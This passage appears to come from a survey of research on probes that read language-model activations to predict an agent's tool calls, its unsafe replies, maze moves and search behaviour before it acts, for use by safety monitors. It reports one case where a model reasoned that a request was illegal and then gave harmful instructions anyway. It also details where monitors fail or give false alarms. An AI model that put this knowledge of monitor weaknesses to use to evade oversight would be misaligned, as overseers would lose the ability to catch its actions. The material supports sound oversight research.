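They had also switched reasoning off, so the next token was the action. In a reasoning model, an early preference has to last through several hundred words before it becomes an action. It would also help a monitor to know which tool the model is about to call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds that information at the last prompt token too. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, replacing that token's attention output in the middle of the network closed about 40% of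 the gap between two tools' first-token scores.

Early prediction from a reasoning model can be much weaker when the prompt contains no obvious cue, as in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation, and it could always do so. After the model was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, its decision could be decoded from the prompt.

Reasoning also greatly changed the original model's behaviour. When it should have stayed silent, Qwen3-8B spoke 99 per cent of the time without reasoning and 23 per cent of the time with it. An early reading of how likely it was to speak would have been a poor predictor of what it eventually did.

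*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reports weak early signals for predicting whether a model would produce a marker it had learned in training. Just before the reasoning began, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. One direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on another, so a high score on a single benchmark may reflect the benchmark more than the model.

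Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes therefore seem to detect a strong leaning toward one choice, but it is unclear how much of that leaning is a decision. A useful next step would be to run each prompt many times with and without reasoning, and select the prompts where reasoning usually reverses the choice. If the early probe predicted the choice made without reasoning on these prompts, it would be detecting an initial preference that the model later abandons, whereas predicting the choice made after reasoning would mean it detects something about the request that reliably leads the model to that choice.

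### Probes for need and risk

A supervisor also wants to know what the agent should do, so a probe can help even if it reads the situation rather than the agent's decision. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two such probes for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One estimates whether the next step requires a tool, and the other rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. The training labels came from the correct next actions in an NVIDIA dataset of multi-step tasks, not from the two models' own choices.

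Before each step, sparse autoencoders split the average activations of the last 32 tokens into features, which served as input to the probes. On new examples from the same dataset, the need probe was right 75.3 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma. About half of the steps needed a tool, so these figures are well above guessing. Simpler probes on the raw activations did better, at 81.8 and 81.0 per cent. Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because a person investigating an alarm can see which features contributed to it.

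Those features don't always make the alarm easier to understand. The strongest features for predicting need had labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language". Removing the top ten changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in four out of ten test steps. This shows which features the probe relies on, but Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model uses them to choose an action.

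In a replay of 760 recorded tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool in 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one. The need probe flagged about 75 per cent of these failures, almost the same as its 74 per cent success rate on all steps that required a tool. The probe therefore seems to detect the need for a tool about equally well whether or not the model is going to call one. This makes it useful for catching omissions, but it would be a mistake to treat its output as the model's plan.

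The risk probe was only slightly more accurate than always guessing "low", scoring 90.3 per cent against 88.8 for GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent against 86.7 for Gemma. Because most calls were low risk, the results for high-risk calls are more informative than overall accuracy. The GPT-OSS probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the other 20 as low. It also wrongly flagged 20 calls as high risk. The raw-activation probe for the same model identified 64 of 83 high-risk calls, with 8 false alarms.

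The definition of risk is also crude. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign each tool a risk level, so every tool that runs shell commands is high risk. The disk agent's command to list a folder would receive the same rating as its command to delete one. Once the agent has written a call, a lookup table of tool names could reproduce these ratings exactly. The probe's only advantage over a reviewer who sees the proposed call is that it can warn earlier.

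To test transfer, the researchers applied the probes to BFCL without retraining. The need probe agreed with the correct action in 87.7 per cent of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7 per cent for Gemma. The paper's error rates imply that about 88 per cent of the steps needed a tool, so a rule that always predicted "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe. The paper nevertheless presents the results as successful transfer.

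The risk probe transferred badly, matching the assigned risk level in fewer than half of the steps for either model. In one stock-trading task, it correctly rated placing an order as high risk, but gave the same rating to looking up the order and checking the account. Tatsat and Shater say that thresholds would need recalibrating for a new set of tools. Some of the disagreement may also come from the assigned levels, since they are based on a rough mapping between two sets of tool names.

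### Unsafe replies

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, applied the same idea to harmful requests. They studied open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and science problems without further safety training. These models often comply with requests they should refuse.

The reasoning text can be a poor guide to what a model will do. In one example, the model reasons that a request is illegal and that it should not respond, then gives harmful instructions anyway. To collect training data for a probe, Chan and colleagues forced the model to reply after each sentence of its reasoning and had an automated judge label each reply as safe or unsafe. They trained the probe to predict the label from the model's activations at the end of the last sentence before the reply.

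The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, including GPT-4.1-nano, classifiers trained to detect harmful text, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The scores below are F1 scores for safe replies, multiplied by 100. F1 combines the share of safe replies that a monitor identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. All results use reasoning of up to 500 tokens.

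| Model | Benchmark | Probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69 | 52 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71 | 52 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 74 | 65 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 55 | 47 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58 | 52 |

The probe has the best F1 score throughout, but its lead depends partly on the measure. A text classifier beat it by 61 to 54 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds. F1 for safe replies also doesn't directly measure how many unsafe replies would get through.

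People found the task difficult too. Seven computer science graduate students tried to predict 60 replies from the reasoning. Those who had seen 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and the others averaged 57. Some students looked for words such as "illegal" but noticed that these weren't consistently connected with the final reply. A probe trained on the same 100 examples did better than either group.

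Chan and colleagues then tested how early the prediction worked. For s1.1-7B, the F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning for a reliable prediction. In a version with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, a probe given 30 to 40 sentences could predict the reply 50 sentences later with an F1 score of 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, the score for predictions that far ahead fell to between 35 and 40.

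The score of 50 at the start must come from the prompt, since the model has not yet reasoned. The model is more likely to refuse some harmful requests than others. The later rise shows that the activations gain information about the reply as the reasoning continues, so the probe's predictions depend on more than the request.

Probes trained on complete reasoning predicted later replies from unfinished reasoning better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early. That would fit the finding in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that later thinking rarely changes a decision to refuse or comply. But a probe that had partly learned to recognise dangerous requests would also work on unfinished reasoning, because the request stays the same. Chan and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the reply,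 and they acknowledge that the link between the two may be only a correlation.

Their claim that the results generalise also needs some qualification. They trained a new probe for each model and benchmark, so the results show that the training method works repeatedly, but not that a probe trained on one set of harmful requests works on another. Transfer between sets of requests matters more for a deployed monitor, because it will face requests that nobody anticipated.

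The method may also need changing for larger models. Chan and colleagues' probe reads a single token, whereas Boppana and colleagues needed attention probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's exam answers. Those probes transferred to harder exam questions, and further training on 20 of the new questions barely changed their accuracy. This doesn't show that they would transfer as well between different kinds of harmful request, because the exam probes always predict one of the same four letters.

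## Following a grid-world agent from map to move

An agent in a maze chooses a series of moves, and a search program can find the best move at every square, so researchers can tell which choices are mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used mazes to study gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

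The model receives each maze as text, with one token per square. This invented example uses the same symbols:

```
# # # # # # #
# A _ _ # G #
# _ # _ # _ #
# _ # _ _ _ #
# _ _ _ # _ #
# _ # _ # _ #
# # # # # # #
```

`A` is the agent, `G` is the goal, `#` is a wall and `_` is open floor. The agent can reach the goal in 8 moves if it goes right first, or 10 if it goes down first. The model reasons in text and then outputs one move (up, down, left or right). Software moves the agent and sends the model the updated maze in a new prompt. This prompt contains none of the earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out the route again before each move.

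Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with those of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. The model chose one of the best available moves 97 per cent of the time in 7 by 7 mazes and 79 per cent of the time in 15 by 15 mazes. In these tests it could see the whole maze, which is an easier situation than most agents face. When the researchers hid unexplored squares, it walked into walls and towards known dead ends.

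### A blurred map

The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. They gave the probe the activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning, along with the coordinates of one square, and had it predict what was in that square. Repeating this for every square produces what they call a cognitive map, a term from research on how animals find their way.

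The map was about 75 per cent accurate before reasoning. That figure somewhat overstates how much the probe read from the activations, because a probe that knows a square's coordinates can label the outer walls without them, and the outer walls make up a third of an 11 by 11 maze. The results for the agent and the goal are more informative, since the probe's best guess for each was, on average, less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest mazes. However, the probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and it located inner walls poorly.

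After reasoning, the map's accuracy fell to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the maze towards choosing the next move. The model can still attend to the text of the maze in its prompt. In a later study of the same model, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked it directly at 15 decision points whether the neighbouring squares were walls. It was right every time, while probes on the activations after reasoning were right 73 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the direction.

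A decoded map might explain an agent's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues found that, averaged over maze sizes and densities, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. But some wrong moves would be right in any slightly altered maze, and the researchers didn't compare the decoded maps with randomly blurred ones. About 87 per cent of all moves were right in the real maze, against 82.5 per cent in the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of the information the model uses.

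### Reading ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's route. They trained a small network, the plan decoder, on 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves together from the activations at three tokens. The decoder has one slot for each move, and every slot draws on the same activations.

The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, which is a better test than predicting them one by one because it can't base a later move on an earlier prediction. A decoder that had just predicted "right, right" could learn that another "right" usually follows, and extend the route without finding it in the activations. The researchers also varied the decoder's size. If the decoder had been solving the maze itself, larger versions should have done better, but a two-layer decoder did best overall and a four-layer one did not consistently improve on it.

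They counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N matched the moves the agent then made. The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time using activations from after reasoning. The activations from after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning did better for sequences of five or more.

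Accuracy was already low by the point of the reversal. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of runs and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Guessing each move at random would get five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes through a maze aren't random. An agent with a goal far to its right will often move right several times in a row, so a decoder that picked up only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

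The agent chooses each move in a separate run, so the decoder must be predicting what the model will choose when it works out the route again from later squares, rather than reading a stored list of moves that the agent will follow. The blurred map in the activations before reasoning could support such predictions, which would explain why those activations do better over longer stretches. For a monitor, an early reading may therefore indicate where the agent is heading, while a reading just before the action is a better guide to its next move.

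### When the preferred move stops changing

Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preference as it reasoned between moves. They used a single 9 by 9 maze in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. Their reasoning data cover 1,276 decisions, with a median of 1,480 reasoning tokens each.

They cut each reasoning trace at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, and forced an answer. At each point k they recorded the probabilities of the four moves and called the most probable one the preferred move, a_k. Their last-change rule places commitment at the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes:

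k* = min { k : a_j = a_k for every j ≥ k }.

The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before committing, the agent switched its preferred move 6.0 times on average. Many of these switches probably made little difference to its progress. The researchers examined a subset of decisions more closely and found 682 switches, of which 161 went from a best move to a worse one and 182 went the other way. The remaining 339 were between two best moves or two worse ones.

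The timing also depended on the move and the length of the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the agent gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, compared with 0.14 when it was up or down. Moves to the right also had the earliest commitment points, with a median of 0.39. The median commitment point was 0.32 in the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 in the longest quarter.

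To compare the preferred move with the text, Okcu and colleagues looked for the first sentence in which the agent settles on its final move and which is not followed by a sentence mentioning a different one. They found such a sentence in 753 of the 1,276 decisions. In nearly all of these, the preferred move stabilised before the sentence appeared, with a median lead of 523 tokens, which would give a monitor several hundred tokens of warning.

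The lead depends on a strict definition of a stated decision. If the model writes "so I should go right" and later mentions going up, even to reject it, the first statement doesn't count. A looser measure is the first mention of any move as a candidate. This came at a median of 0.30 of the way through the text, and only 37 per cent of decisions reached the commitment point before it. A reader would therefore usually have seen at least one option before the preference settled, though not necessarily the one the agent chose.

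### Two rules on the same trace

Scalena and colleagues' rule for exam answers, described earlier, defines the point of commitment as the largest rise in confidence. The two rules give different points of commitment in the invented trace below.

| Step | Preferred move | Its probability | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 0.34 | |
| 1 | Up | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Right | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Left | 0.50 | 0.05 |
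| 4 | Right | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Right | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 6 | Right | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The last-change rule gives step 4, where the preference moves to "right" for the last time. The largest-jump rule gives step 6. At step 4 the model is almost as likely to choose another move as "right", so calling it committed seems premature. By step 6 it is confident, but the largest-jump rule doesn't account for the fact that it would have made the same move two steps earlier.

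A third rule combines the two ideas. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no questions. They placed commitment at the first point where the model gives its eventual answer a probability of at least 0.88 and does not favour the other answer again before stating its verdict. With the same threshold, the agent in the invented trace would commit at step 6.

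The best of these rules depends on the purpose. If an overseer wants to know how early the action could have been predicted, the last-change rule is more useful. If a false alarm would cause serious problems, it makes sense to require confidence as well.

### What a monitor can know during the run

A monitor can't apply any of these rules during the run. At step 4 of the invented trace, it couldn't tell that this preference for "right" would last longer than the one at step 2.

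It can read the current preference, the model's confidence, and how long the preference has held. From earlier runs, it can also estimate how often such preferences later changed. In Okcu and colleagues' data, the chance that the preferred move would change at the next test fell from 13.3 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 per cent in the last tenth. When the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was still 8.9 per cent.

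The 8.9 per cent figure is too optimistic for a live monitor. It covers only confidence in the move that the agent finally made, which can't be identified in advance. A live monitor would also pick up confident preferences for moves that the model later abandons, so the share followed by a switch would be higher. In the 8.9 per cent of cases, though, the model switches away from its eventual move and then returns to it, so an alarm would have named the right action even though the preference had not settled.

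Okcu and colleagues tried to predict, as a monitor might, whether the model would switch from a best move to a worse one within three sentences. They tested this at 5,283 points where the model preferred a best move, and it switched at 347 of them. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random ranking would score 0.066. A predictor using the model's progress, its confidence and the latest change in its preferences scored 0.273, and adding the model's answers to questions about the maze raised the score to 0.334. This is much better than chance, but a monitor with that score would still miss many switches or raise many false alarms.

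Simple stopping rules are unreliable on exam questions too. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied two of them to finished traces from five models. Stopping at a confidence above 0.95 gave a wrong answer 44 per cent of the time, and stopping after three identical answers in a row did so 64 per cent of the time. Some of these answers would also have been wrong at the end of the trace, so the figures don't show how often the model would have changed its answer.

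The wording of the forced question can also cause errors. According to *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), two differently worded prompts produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues used one fixed wording, which may have produced some of the early preferences they measured. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* proposes requiring the answers to two wordings to agree, which might help, but does not test this. Zhang and colleagues report that detectors calibrated on earlier runs could predict the final answer in their controlled tasks, although simpler live rules stopped too early.

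### Gradual or sharp?

Okcu and colleagues describe commitment as gradual. On average, the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Scalena and colleagues found a sharp transition on exam questions. Both groups studied gpt-oss-20b, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

Part of the gradual rise may come from averaging. If the probability jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 in a single sentence in every decision, but at a different place each time, the average over a thousand decisions would still rise smoothly. Scalena and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the largest and second-largest jumps within each trace. They also plotted the confidence at every step of a set of mathematics traces and found that most values were close to either the starting level or the final one.

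Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, because six switches per decision is a lot. Also, the median last change came 49% of the way through the reasoning, but the probability of the eventual move didn't rise above 0.8 for good until a median of 65%. If one large jump had settled most decisions, these two points should have been closer together.

The choice of traces also matters. Scalena and colleagues filtered out traces in which confidence rose by less than 0.5, while Okcu and colleagues kept every decision. Confidence in a decision to move right started at 0.66 on average, which is too high to rise by 0.5. A similar filter would have removed many of the maze decisions that changed least.

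The tasks differ too. A mathematics problem often has one step that produces the answer, such as subtracting the numbers counted twice. In a maze, the model must assemble a route from many squares, and each wall it reads may slightly change which move it prefers. Okcu and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning sentences, and 68 per cent of those before commitment were about reading the maze, compared with 29 per cent afterwards. Another 45 per cent of the sentences after commitment were about working out the solution, so the preferred move often stabilised before the model finished working out the route.

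The timing varies widely even on a single benchmark. *Settle* looked for the point from which the answer stayed correct on MATH-500, and found medians between 0.19 and 0.32 among the traces that had one. On the same questions, the convergence points in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* clustered around 0.8. The two studies used different rules and models. Applying both rules to the same traces would be the obvious way to settle the question, but nobody has done so yet. Until then, 0.49 is best treated as a result for one model in one maze.

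### Correct facts and wrong moves

The model's preferred move usually switched without any change in which questions about the maze it answered correctly. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions at successive points in its reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. At the 682 switches, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 times. In three other decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though the model had correctly answered that the way was blocked.

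These questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings. The best move often depends on a wall several squares away, so the model may have switched because it had just found a dead end further along the route. The collisions are stronger evidence that an agent can fail to act on available information, but there were only three.

The researchers also tried to measure this failure directly. They used a probe to estimate where the agent was, and a second model, fitted to its past choices, to estimate how much it valued each square. The "belief-action gap" is the expected value of the best move under that estimate minus the expected value of the move the agent made:

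R = max_a Q(a) − Q(a_made).

In the paper's constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probe's estimate of the agent's state became less precise.

This suggests that reasoning makes the moves more consistent with the available information, but the value estimates are poor. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The gap may have shrunk partly because the second model described the agent's choices better after reasoning.

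### What changes the move

To find out what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues first edited the text of 240 unfinished traces. To each they added a sentence in which the model appears to double-check the maze and conclude that its second-choice move is correct. They then forced the model to answer. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the agent had eventually made.

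| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the suggested move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference only 9.6 per cent of the time, so the content of the suggestion mattered. Confident preferences were harder to change, but a single false sentence usually changed even those with confidence above 0.95. A preference that would have lasted to the end of an undisturbed run may therefore have little of the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman considers part of intention.

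The experiment is limited because the model had to answer immediately after the added sentence, without a chance to check it against the maze. Garcia's tests, described earlier, showed that some models readily copy a stated answer, and something similar may have happened here. If the model had continued reasoning, it might have corrected the error and returned to its original move. The results show how the sentence affects the model's current preference, but not how often it would change the move the agent makes.

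In a second test, the researchers paired the maze from one decision with the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The forced answer followed the reasoning much more often than the maze. On average, the move from the borrowed reasoning had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the maze. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the answer in only 5.8 per cent of cases.

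Changing the activations had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues worked on the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer. A readout from these tokens predicted how decisive the model was, meaning how strongly it favoured one move over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Some of that probably reflected the length of the reasoning, which gave a correlation of 0.64 without any activations. They then tried to change the move in several ways:

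- Steering towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases. A random direction of the same size also produced it in 3.6 per cent.
- Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the other decision's move.
- Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens, in the layer where this worked best, produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

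The last result probably reflects more than disruption of the model. The replacement changed the preferred move in 25.0 per cent of cases, and most of those changes were to the intended move. If it had only disrupted the model, about a third of the changes would probably have been to that move.

The edits may have done so little because the model can still attend to the maze and to hundreds of earlier reasoning tokens. An added sentence, by contrast, affects every layer at its own tokens and comes just before the answer. Where the edits were made may also matter, since steering did reverse many tool calls in other models. Okcu and colleagues had no edit known to work in gpt-oss-20b to compare theirs with, and they say their results don't show the activations to be irrelevant.

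Arghal and colleagues got a similar result with patching. They made pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. Copying activations from one maze to the other in a single layer changed none of 456 moves. Copying them in all layers changed the move when done at the maze's tokens or at the token just before the move. But replacing the activations at the maze's tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other maze, so the first of these two results doesn't help locate the plan.

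*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls information steerable only if editing it makes the model act as it would if the input itself had changed. The maze map is decodable, but it failed this stricter test in the single-layer experiments.

Steering can also give only partial control. Zhang and colleagues used it to shift their model's preference between yes and no slightly, but this rarely reversed the preference and did not reliably change the final answer. A confident reading also doesn't show which runs an edit would change. In a medical question-answering task, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

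## Whether a search agent settles early, measured over repeated runs

The maze agent received a fresh prompt before every move, so its earlier reasoning couldn't mislead it. A search agent usually keeps its earlier thoughts, searches and results in the prompt, so one bad search can affect everything it does afterwards.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop that many search agents still use. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a search query. Software runs the search and returns the text it finds, called an observation. The model reads all of this and writes its next thought.

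Suppose someone asks whether a film's director was older than its composer, and two films share the title. If the first search returns the wrong film, the agent will probably name the wrong director in its next thought, then find that person's date of birth in its next search. Every observation is accurate and the agent seems to be making progress, but its answer will be about the wrong film.

Yao and colleagues attributed 23 per cent of a sample of their agent's wrong answers to searches that returned nothing useful, and found that the model had difficulty recovering from them. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four newer models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Llama 3.1 70B's runs had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 4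 to 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7 per cent of the time on questions where its runs split early and 85.8 per cent where they split later. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the path, though difficult questions could cause both the early split and the errors.

How much the early steps matter depends on the task. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled failed runs by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find, about 78 per cent of failures began while the agent was still looking for a direction. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the figure was about 6 per cent. BrowseComp runs succeeded only 25 per cent of the time when they investigated specific candidates but rarely switched between them, and 26 per cent of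 the time when they switched often without a specific candidate.

### Comparing ten runs of one question

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to detect from activations whether an agent had settled on an approach. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. Half of the questions were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and the other half needed at least two retrieval steps.

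Mehta and Datta compare separate runs at the same step and call similarity between the runs' activations "representational commitment". Unlike the commitment point, this similarity doesn't rule out a later change. For example, ten runs could have similar activations at step 4 and all change direction at step 6.

For each run, they take the activations **h** at the last token of a step. The cosine similarity of two runs is

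cos(**h**_i, **h**_j) = (**h**_i · **h**_j) / (|**h**_i| |**h**_j|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The measure is the average over all pairs of runs. In Llama each list has 8,192 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Say that three runs on the film question have activations A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (5, 0) at step 4. Each has length 5.

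| Pair | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 | 0.96 |
| A and C | (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 | 0.60 |
| B and C | (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 | 0.80 |

The average is 0.79. If run C had found the same article as run B and ended with the same activations, (4, 3), the average would be 0.97, whether that article was about the right film or the wrong one.

The researchers also measured how steady the agent's behaviour was, mainly by the coefficient of variation of the number of steps (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For example, three runs of 4, 6 and 8 steps have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so the coefficient is 0.33. Because the agent can take quite different actions in runs of equal length, the researchers also counted the distinct sequences of actions across the ten runs.

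### Similar activations, steadier runs

At step 4, questions with more similar activations tended to have steadier runs. The correlation in a middle layer was −0.35 over 94 questions (95 per cent confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16), which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between questions. Run length varied about a quarter as much in the 25 per cent of questions with the most similar activations as in the 25 per cent with the least similar. The first two steps showed no such pattern.

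Mehta and Datta found this result by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained statistically significant after they corrected for that many tests. They then looked for the same negative correlation in two other models and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps.

| Model | Benchmark | Step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
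| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 5 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | −0.83 |

The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable. The reported sizes are probably somewhat too large, because for the replications the researchers reported results from the layers and steps where the correlation was strongest. These layers and steps differed between models and tasks, so anyone using the measure would have to find them again for each new agent.

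### Mostly a matter of what the agent has read

Runs that retrieve the same articles have similar text in their prompts, which by itself would make their activations similar. Mehta and Datta tested this by scoring how much the retrieved text overlapped between runs, giving more weight to rare words. This score predicted steadiness better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once they controlled for it, the link between activations and steadiness was not significant (0.09). An overseer could therefore have better predicted whether an agent's runs would stay alike by comparing their search results, which requires no access to the model's internals.

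The link also appeared only on the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones. This may be because a comparison question names the two things to look up, so runs that find both articles have little room to differ. The researchers say their data don't explain the difference.

Similar activations don't show that the agent is right, either. On 62 of the questions, Llama was right in at least 80 per cent of its runs, and the average similarity was 0.903. On another 21, it was confidently wrong, giving the same answer in most runs but the right answer in at most 20 per cent. The average similarity for this group was 0.932, which was not significantly different. The confidently wrong runs varied about twice as much in length as the correct ones, so high similarity didn't go with steady behaviour in this comparison.

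Some of the 21 may not have been wrong. The main analysis appears to use a strict scoring rule, under which Llama's accuracy was 70 per cent. In a later experiment on the same questions, the unmodified agent scored 92 per cent under a rule that also accepted close matches, and only 4 of the 100 questions were consistently wrong. Mehta had found the same problem on HotpotQA, where a program marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". The overlap between right and wrong runs is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although consistent errors do occur. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when coding agents failed to fix a bug and did not notice, their five attempts were nearly identical.

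*DeepRewind* (2026) defines premature commitment as accepting or rejecting a claim, or drafting a conclusion, before gathering enough evidence. A similarity score doesn't measure how much evidence would be enough, so it can't show that an agent settled too early. To show that, an experimenter would have to introduce evidence that ought to change the agent's mind and see whether it does. Mehta and Datta say they did not observe an agent rejecting such a correction.

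### A monitor that needs three runs

Mehta and Datta also trained a classifier to predict, from activations at step 4, whether the agent's complete runs on a question would be steady or variable. Its AUROC was 0.81 (95 per cent interval 0.68 to 0.94) with three partial runs per question and 0.97 with ten.

The 0.97 figure comes from an easier version of the task, which compares the steadiest fifth of questions with the least steady fifth and leaves out the 60 per cent in between. The three-run result is on the same curve, so it probably has the same limitation. When the researchers split all the questions at the median, the same ten-run classifier scored 0.73. A live monitor would also have to handle the questions in the middle.

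Agreement between answers may be more useful if the aim is to avoid errors. Mehta had agents answer only when three complete runs agreed. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy from 74–82 per cent to 87–88 per cent, but the agents answered only 54–62 per cent of the questions. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one percentage point. Agreement early in a run was much less informative. Whether the runs had taken the same actions by step 2 predicted whether the majority answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

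Repeating a search does no harm, but the disk agent can permanently delete a folder on its first run. To check whether its runs agree, a supervisor would have to give each run its own copy of the files or stop every run before its first irreversible command. *GraphACM* (2026), which also measures consistency over repeated runs, warns against using consistency alone to authorise consequential actions.

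### Telling the agent to commit

To see whether they could make the agent settle, Mehta and Datta added an instruction at step 3 to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy" and not start over. For comparison, they added neutral text of the same length telling the agent to carry on as normal. All runs for a question had the same history up to that point.

| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy (%) |
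|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3 |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8 |

Run length varied 28 per cent less with the instruction than with the neutral text. It varied 15 per cent less than with no added text, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve, and the agent still failed all four questions it had consistently got wrong.

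The neutral text made the activations more similar, but the runs became, if anything, less steady. Similarity can therefore rise just because the runs contain the same added words. Steering the activations directly made the runs steadier on two of the five questions tested and had no effect or a slightly bad one on the other three. So the similarity measure predicts steadiness to some extent, but there is little evidence that it captures a cause of steadiness.

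Keeping several possibilities open seems a better way to improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had an agent propose up to five directions, explore each separately and compare the evidence before answering. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. Much of the gain probably came from making more attempts, since a majority vote over five ordinary runs reached 56.7 per cent. However, their method used about 29 per cent fewer tool calls than the vote.

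### Asking the agent what it is doing

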